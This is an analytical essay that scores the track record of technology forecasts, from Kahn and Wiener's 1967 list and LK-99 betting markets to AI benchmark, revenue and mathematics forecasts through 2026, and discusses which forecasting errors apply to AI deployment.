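The best-known list appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It contained 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", and about 45% met that standard. The experts gave high ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and low ratings to those of human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about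 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications were right, compared with under half in the other fields.

Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers weaker readings but concludes that they probably did expect that share to come true. The book's second list, of "less likely" innovations, has odds equivalent to between 17% and 83%, so the first 100 must have been above 83%. If they gave every forecast 92.5% and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.47. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Even at 83% they would have scored 0.39, so they were badly overconfident whichever reading is right.

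Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a kinder verdict on three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, chose them because he wanted forecasters who were famous for something other than being right. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Arb concluded in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly hover.

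Choosing the writers by fame may not have removed the selection bias. A commenter on Karnofsky's article suggested that science fiction with ridiculous ideas about the future is less likely to become a classic. Karnofsky also had a reason to prefer the more favorable reading, because he was using the result to argue that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

Dan Luu was much harsher. He found that, of the futurists on Wikipedia's list whose predictions were clear enough to score, the best got 10% right and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. By contrast, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, found the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 "respectably high", and Karnofsky puts it at 76%.

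Part of the disagreement comes from how the scorers treat unclear cases. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasts are clearly right, 40 are clearly wrong and 30 are near misses. Dropping the near misses, as Karnofsky did, gives a hit rate of 43% (30 of 70). Counting them as wrong, as Luu did, gives 30%, and counting them as right gives 60%.

A forecaster's score also depends on how scorers combine the judges' ratings. When volunteers judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, about 12% of their individual ratings were "true". But they disagreed so much that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true".

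Another reason is that the predictions weren't equally hard. By 2022 the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions. Heinlein earned easy points by predicting that there would be no time travel. Military forecasters may have had an advantage too, since armies pay for many of the technologies they expect. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction, but Karnofsky acknowledges having no clear benchmark for a good score. Kott and Perconti warn that differences in method could prevent researchers from comparing their assessments.

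Luu's strict scoring is more useful to someone planning around a date, because a near miss can still ruin the plan, while Karnofsky's is fairer for judging whether futurists notice the right technologies. Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that futurists were far better at judging what would be feasible than when it would happen or which products would make commercial sense. That pattern fits superconductors, nanotubes and graphene well. The missed dates of the four technologies are ordinary by the standard of these studies.

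### LK-99

Forecasts about new materials almost never come with probabilities, but in 2023 thousands of people bet on whether one claim was true. On 22 July, researchers in Seoul posted two papers on LK-99, a lead mineral with added copper. They claimed it superconducted at ordinary pressure up to 127°C, which would have made it the first superconductor to work without cooling.

On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, traders soon put the chance that other laboratories would confirm the LK-99 claim at roughly 20%. The estimate rose to around 50% at the start of August, after a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted encouraging calculations and a Chinese group released a video of a fragment partly floating above a magnet. About a week later it was below 10%. Other laboratories had found no superconductivity, and chemists traced the sudden drop in resistance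 to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes its structure at about 104°C. A German group then made pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators.

The market's Brier score was 0.04 at 20%, 0.25 at the peak and at most 0.01 a week later. A well-calibrated market will sometimes rise this high on a false claim, so one spike isn't enough to tell whether the traders overreacted. If claims that start at 20% come true 20% of the time, up to 40% of them should touch 50%, and half of those should then fail, so up to a quarter of the false claims would reach 50% before collapsing.

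The starting figure of 20% is easier to criticise. Physicists had announced room-temperature superconductors many times, and no such claim at ordinary pressure had survived. A forecaster who relied on that reference class might have said 2% and scored 0.0004. But the same forecaster might have said 2% about Bednorz and Müller's ceramic in 1986 and scored 0.96.

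## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Some forecasts about AI have been far too early and others far too late. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field wrongly expected machines to match people within a few decades. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated what AI could do. In 2026, AI achieved two of the most famous results in mathematics years or decades before most of them had predicted. Moving every date later, as the record of wonder materials might suggest, would have made most of those recent forecasts worse.

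### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within 10 years. It took 40 years, a delay ratio of 4. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24. The predicted wait for the assembler also failed to shrink over time.

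Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the common view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI against the original texts. Optimism did peak between 1956 and 1973, but the usual quotations exaggerate it. Simon's line that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do" comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

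The field was more cautious than its famous members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. No such machine existed by 2022, so the most cautious 42% were right.

A second boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about selling "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One such system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The claim of repeated hype therefore combines one failed wave of forecasts about AI's capabilities with one wave of commercial forecasts, and a base rate for false alarms about human-level AI would be based on a single episode.

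### Tests and tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

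| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But all four depended on AI models improving faster than expected, so by the same numbers the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43. The forecasts were still bad, but they were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

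The same people were too optimistic about industrial hardware. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 32 times the actual tonnage, and the experts' was 60 times. Their hardware errors resemble those about wonder materials, and they show that the same forecasters didn't underestimate AI progress simply because they were pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

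Shorter-term forecasts by people closer to the field have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of one such exercise. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals, forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

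| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
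| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two of the five tests, underestimated progress on two and slightly overestimated it on one. Their revenue forecast was worse, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The bolder respondents tripled that figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result. The group also gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in three areas, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge any forecaster.

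Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated progress again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts and those of others. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a bolder forecast than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

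Todd gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one in case the speedup didn't last. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects another two will predict gains that are far too small.

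### Surveys whose dates moved

Researchers' dates for more distant milestones have also tended to move earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many individual milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016, while their dates for human-level AI barely changed. The larger shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that regularly polls AI researchers. The year by which the combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The organisers recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023, so a different mix of people may explain part of the change.

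If forecasters were using all the available evidence, they would be about equally likely to move a predicted date earlier or later, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they had been too slow to update. A move to an earlier date doesn't prove that the old date was wrong, since the event hasn't happened yet.

When a forecast is revised, it helps to ask what changed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI fully automating coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was that he now thought the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he had also lowered the threshold from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months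 (log₂3 × 4), roughly a third of the shift.

### Scenarios graded by their authors and others

Kokotajlo and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. These paces correspond to delay ratios of 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65) and 1.3, far lower than those of most forecasts about wonder materials.

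Forecasters who grade themselves can choose generous methods, but these two mostly chose the harsher option. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised their result from 58–66% to 75–84%. Their published curve for the length of coding tasks contained an error. AI advanced at only 66% of the pace of that curve, though it was slightly ahead of the one they had meant to publish. The published curve is the fairer test because it's the one readers saw. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast.

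An older scenario, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, written by an outsider, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. The main prediction, AGI by 2027, is still open.

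### Forecasts that were too fast

Predictions that became famous have a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small website that tracks "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and found one correct, the olympiad gold medal. The four incorrect forecasts were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

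The radiology forecast is the most instructive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. He was forecasting both a capability, reading scans, and its deployment in hospitals. Software became good at many scan-reading tasks, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, talk to other doctors and carry legal responsibility. Ten years later hospitals still train radiologists, so the ratio of actual to forecast time for deployment is above 2.

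Driverless cars show the same gap. In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. It closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix in October 2020. A forecast of the first driverless taxi by 2021 would therefore have been right, but forecasts of large fleets by then were badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects city-by-city regulation to keep driverless cars below a 7% share in 2027.

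Large job losses haven't happened either. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no big effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and they were right. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. One year has now passed, and the five-year period ends in 2030.

The Ledger's 20% success rate makes company leaders look worse than Todd's estimate does. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3. Both figures can be right, because a prediction that comes true shortly after a strict deadline still counts as a failure. The Ledger's treatment of Sam Altman of OpenAI is also harsh, because he wrote only that we "may see" the first agents join the workforce in 2025. That wording is as hard to prove wrong as Schriesheim's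 "could well be" about superconductors.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2026, people had solved one. On 8 September that year, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a second, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several computer proof-checkers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

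These results make a good test because people had published dates and probabilities for them. Some of the forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. The scores are delay ratios for dates and Brier scores for probabilities. For scoring, the computer-checked proofs count as solutions.

| Forecast | Date or probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem of Millennium difficulty | About 2054 (median) | Ratio 0.06 |
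| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025: his team and its partners solve one | 1 to 1.5 years | For any team: ratio 1.6 (near end), 1.1 (far end) |
| Metaculus: AI solves one before July 2025 | 1% | Brier 0.0001 |
| Metaculus, July 2025: Riemann hypothesis settled | April 2044 (median) | Ratio 0.07 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025: AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2027 | 10% (median) | Brier 0.81 |
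| Manifold, early 2026: Riemann hypothesis proved by 2028 | About 25% | Brier 0.56 |
| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, October 2026: Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | Ratio below 0.01 |
| Metaculus, days before the proof: Riemann hypothesis | 2035 (median) | Ratio below 0.01 |

The first row comes from Todd, whose own estimate was 7% by December 2027. The 1% is from Metaculus users, in response to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa). That 1% was a good forecast, and anyone who had checked the record in mid-2025 would have concluded that the sceptics understood the subject best. The 2044 date comes from a listing beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021), and the Manifold figure comes from *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a market with very few traders. *Has the Riemann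 hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports the last two dates.

Medians make some of these forecasters look more certain than they were. In July 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis ran from June 2030 to February 2075, so users assigned a probability of up to a quarter to a solution before mid-2030. It is also slightly unfair to judge users by the forecast from days before the proof, because many don't update their numbers, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

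A question's conditions can also make its forecast look more pessimistic than it is. Many of the sceptics in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and that the one previous award took more than seven, so they were partly forecasting how long the award would take. A Metaculus question with a median of December 2035 required an AI working independently and publication in a journal, so even the 2026 proofs might not settle it soon. OpenAI's September result solved the problem as written, but Scientific American reported that it used an outside force that many experts thought should not be part of the problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster removed that doubt in November with a stronger result. Such conditions can explain an error of several years, but not dates of 2044 or 2054.

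The panel's reasons help explain the rest. Optimists cited Hassabis's statement, the olympiad medals and the fact that a computer can check a proof. Sceptics mostly argued that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while Millennium problems need new concepts that current AI could not produce. They also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That base rate is a sound way to predict the next human solution, but it works only if whoever is working on the problems stays about as capable as before. Hassabis, who had a product to promote, gave the most accurate date in the table, although another company's AI was the first to solve one of the problems.

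A sceptic could object that with hundreds of open problems to try, AI was bound to solve some famous ones, and that people chose these as tests only afterwards. This objection has some force for Navier–Stokes but is weak for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for years as a sign of very powerful AI. The Riemann hypothesis may also have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, a researcher who warns about the dangers of AI, accepted that possibility in a reply that Häggström quotes, but said that much better AI methods might also be easier to find than expected.

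On a real-money prediction market, the odds that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved by 2028 then rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called that an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

### Do capability and deployment errors run in opposite directions?

The record of AI forecasts doesn't fit neatly with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. His remark implies that capability forecasts should tend to be too slow and deployment forecasts too fast.

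| | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2022 tournament; most forecasts about mathematics | Several tests in the 2025 survey | Simon and Good; *AI 2027*, slightly |
| Deployment | Revenue; AI's share of work tasks | No large effect yet on jobs or output | Radiologists; driverless fleets |

Whether a forecast was too slow or too fast seems to depend more on who made it than on whether it was about capability or deployment. People in surveys and tournaments usually underestimated how quickly both capabilities and revenue would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Famous individuals often overestimated the pace of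 both. Surveys record everyone's answer, whereas journalists repeat the boldest ones. Much of the apparent evidence that forecasters are too slow about capability and too fast about deployment comes from comparing surveys about capability with celebrities' predictions about deployment.

Customers started paying for AI sooner than forecasters expected, but the predicted replacement of whole occupations has been late. The claim that deployment forecasts are too fast therefore fits better if it covers only the social-effect stage of the six-stage ladder, measured by jobs and economic output, and not the large-market stage, measured by revenue. This pattern rests on a few years of data, mostly from a handful of American companies, and the errors aren't independent, since better models raise both test scores and revenue. There are also far fewer scored forecasts about jobs than about tests, so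 the evidence that deployment forecasts are too fast is weaker than the evidence that recent capability forecasts were too slow.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and many people give his view extra weight because he has thought about the subject for so long. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued against this deference in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, using a failed forecast about a wonder material as evidence.

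In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. It had still not arrived by 2026, so the delay ratio (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait) was above 2.4. Machines could already make any DNA sequence and position single atoms, and he took this evidence that the technology was possible as a sign that it was close. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he expected a small group with little computing power to make the decisive advance, but progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

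Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has a habit of making dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. He concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has studied the subject for a long time. He still says the risk from AI deserves extremely serious attention.

Garfinkel concedes that the example may be unfair, because Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999 and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. But he argues that 20 isn't that young, that Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject, and that the belief closely resembles his current one. He adds that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early mistakes, has mainly regretted overlooking the danger of AI, not being overconfident. This partly answers the objection. Still, a forecast made at 20 is weaker evidence about someone in middle age than a recent one, and the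 2008 debate, when Yudkowsky was in his late twenties, is a better example.

The choice of examples is a more serious weakness. Garfinkel himself calls them "cherry-picked" and says a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Suppose a careful forecaster makes a dramatic error in 10% of forecasts and a careless one in 30%, and each has made 30 forecasts. A critic looking for three dramatic errors would find them in the careless forecaster's record more than 99% of the time, but also in the careful one's 59% of the time. If someone starts at even odds, finding three such errors should therefore raise the chance that the forecaster is careless only to about 63%. A complete count of hits and misses would be much stronger evidence.

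A defender can also find good examples. By early 2022, Yudkowsky had publicly given at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. In that year's forecasting tournament, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts gave 8.6%. His forecast was better than theirs, but it is a single hand-picked example.

Even a complete record might not show how far to trust his estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found that all the correlations were close to zero.

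## Which of the errors carry over to AI

Correcting AI forecasts for every error in the wonder-material record would overcorrect them, because AI lacks some of the conditions behind those errors. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, customers pay for each version while the next is in development, and AI now helps researchers build better AI. But several of the errors came from how people make and report forecasts, and those are just as common in AI forecasts. When an error affects capability and deployment forecasts differently, it usually affects deployment forecasts more.

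### Copies, chips and electricity

Yield isn't a problem for AI models as it is for superconducting tape, where every metre costs money and can have defects. A model is a file of numbers, and each copy works as well as the original. Competitors also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best freely available models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced ones. By contrast, mass-produced graphene sheets still can't match hand-peeled flakes.

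But running all those copies takes chips and electricity, which may replace manufacturing as the bottleneck. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It listed slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit) as limits on growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

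Computing capacity has so far grown very fast despite the shortages. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

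Growth at that rate seems unlikely to last until 2030. At 2.6-fold a year for five years, computing capacity would grow almost 120-fold, while the electricity for all data centres would only double. AI could take a larger share of that electricity, but chips would still have to do far more computing per watt. Otherwise, growth will slow or the agency's projection is too low. The projection assumes governments' stated policies, and the agency's 2009 solar forecast, which made a similar assumption, was far too low. Electricity is a good reason to doubt a forecast of very heavy AI use in 2030, but it doesn't show when growth must stop.

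AI prices have fallen much faster than those of any of the materials. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as a faster fall than for any other transformative technology in history. In the earlier learning-curve example, a material that started at ten times the incumbent's cost would need 18 years to close the gap on the solar-panel curve, but only about 11 months if its cost fell 13-fold a year.

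How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found declines of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. Even at 3.2-fold, closing a tenfold gap would take two years.

But those are prices for a fixed level of performance, and many customers want the newest model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top public model, is already too expensive for many tasks. Cheaper computing also doesn't reduce the cost of having people check the results. Suppose an AI draft costs $50 in computing and a person's check costs $100. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would cut the total only from $150 to about $104.

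The manufacturing error therefore mostly doesn't carry over to capability forecasts, since one working copy is enough to show that AI can do a task, although training the next model still takes a lot of chips. The error partly carries over to deployment forecasts, because millions of users need chips and electricity at the same time.

### From test scores to finished work

AI companies report their best test scores, much as materials laboratories reported the strength of their best fibre. Copies of an AI model perform as well as the one tested, but a test is usually tidier than a job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that the model can do ordinary office work, which neither test measures.

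In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But if a person had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes every time.

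Some of the mistakes were basic failures of judgement. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's clean chart style and still produced a cluttered chart.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A forecaster who had only the index could not have predicted that gap. But if Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points in a few weeks.

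Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI models do better on tests than in real work. Test designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Companies also sometimes train their models for the test. Some tests are also poor. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify only one. It found flaws in three and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

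Two larger tests of professional work also show a gap. The Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every model tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest level. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI and paid professionals' work on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best AI matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

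A sixfold rise like that can have almost no effect on how many clients use AI. Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours, and judging an AI's attempt takes 2 hours. A client who tries the AI first and turns to a person only if it fails needs an average of 2 + 10 × (1 − q) hours of human time, where q is the chance that the AI's work is good enough.

| Chance that the AI's work is good enough | Expected hours of human time |
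|---|---|
| No AI used | 10 |
| 2.5% | 11.8 |
| 15.8% | 10.4 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 60% | 6 |

On these assumptions, AI starts to save time only above 20%. AI use could therefore barely change for a year or more while capability improves, then rise quickly. Epoch has already passed this point with basic chart-making, which it dropped from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually gets a chart right the first time and staff now partly automate that step.

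Measures of output can mislead too. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some of the extra code may improve the software, but anyone who took 180% as the gain in finished software would overstate that gain sixfold.

Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, accepts that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But Kwa argues from standard economic models that AI coding tools alone must have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. The argument depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

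Mistaking the best sample for the average barely affects a capability forecast that names a test, because the test score is what the forecaster predicted. It does affect forecasts that AI will do a whole job, and nearly all deployment forecasts.

### Buyers and competitors

AI companies sell each model while they build the next, whereas nobody could have sold a partly built assembler. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and an annual rate of 8-fold for the part of 2026 it covers. Higher revenue pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

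So AI as a whole doesn't have the problem that Bayer had with nanotubes, a long list of uses but no large buyer, though a single AI product still can. Companies could also repeat the error on a larger scale, building too much despite having plenty of customers, if they commit to spending that makes sense only with 8-fold revenue growth and revenue then doubles.

Improving competitors are a smaller problem for AI forecasts than they were for graphene or nanotube forecasts. They don't affect capability forecasts, because the questions on a test don't get harder over time. In deployment forecasts, AI usually competes with people, who don't get several times cheaper every few years as silicon transistors did. But people can use AI themselves, so a forecast that AI will replace accountants has to compare the AI with an accountant who uses the same AI, checks its work and takes legal responsibility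 for the result. The newest models also compete with last year's, which are much cheaper and good enough for many customers. There's little direct evidence on how much either effect delays deployment.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Of the four technologies, only the assembler was supposed to help build more of itself, and nobody ever built one. AI has started to do something similar. The best evidence comes from an unpaid assessment of Anthropic by METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

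METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A milestone forecast to be four years away at the old pace would be 2.1 years away at 1.9 times that pace, 2.9 years away at 1.4 times and 3.6 years away at 1.1 times.

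Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared steady trends with several kinds of accelerating curve and found acceleration on several measures, but perhaps not on tasks whose results are hard to check. Much office work is hard to check, so a doubling on tests may not carry over to it.

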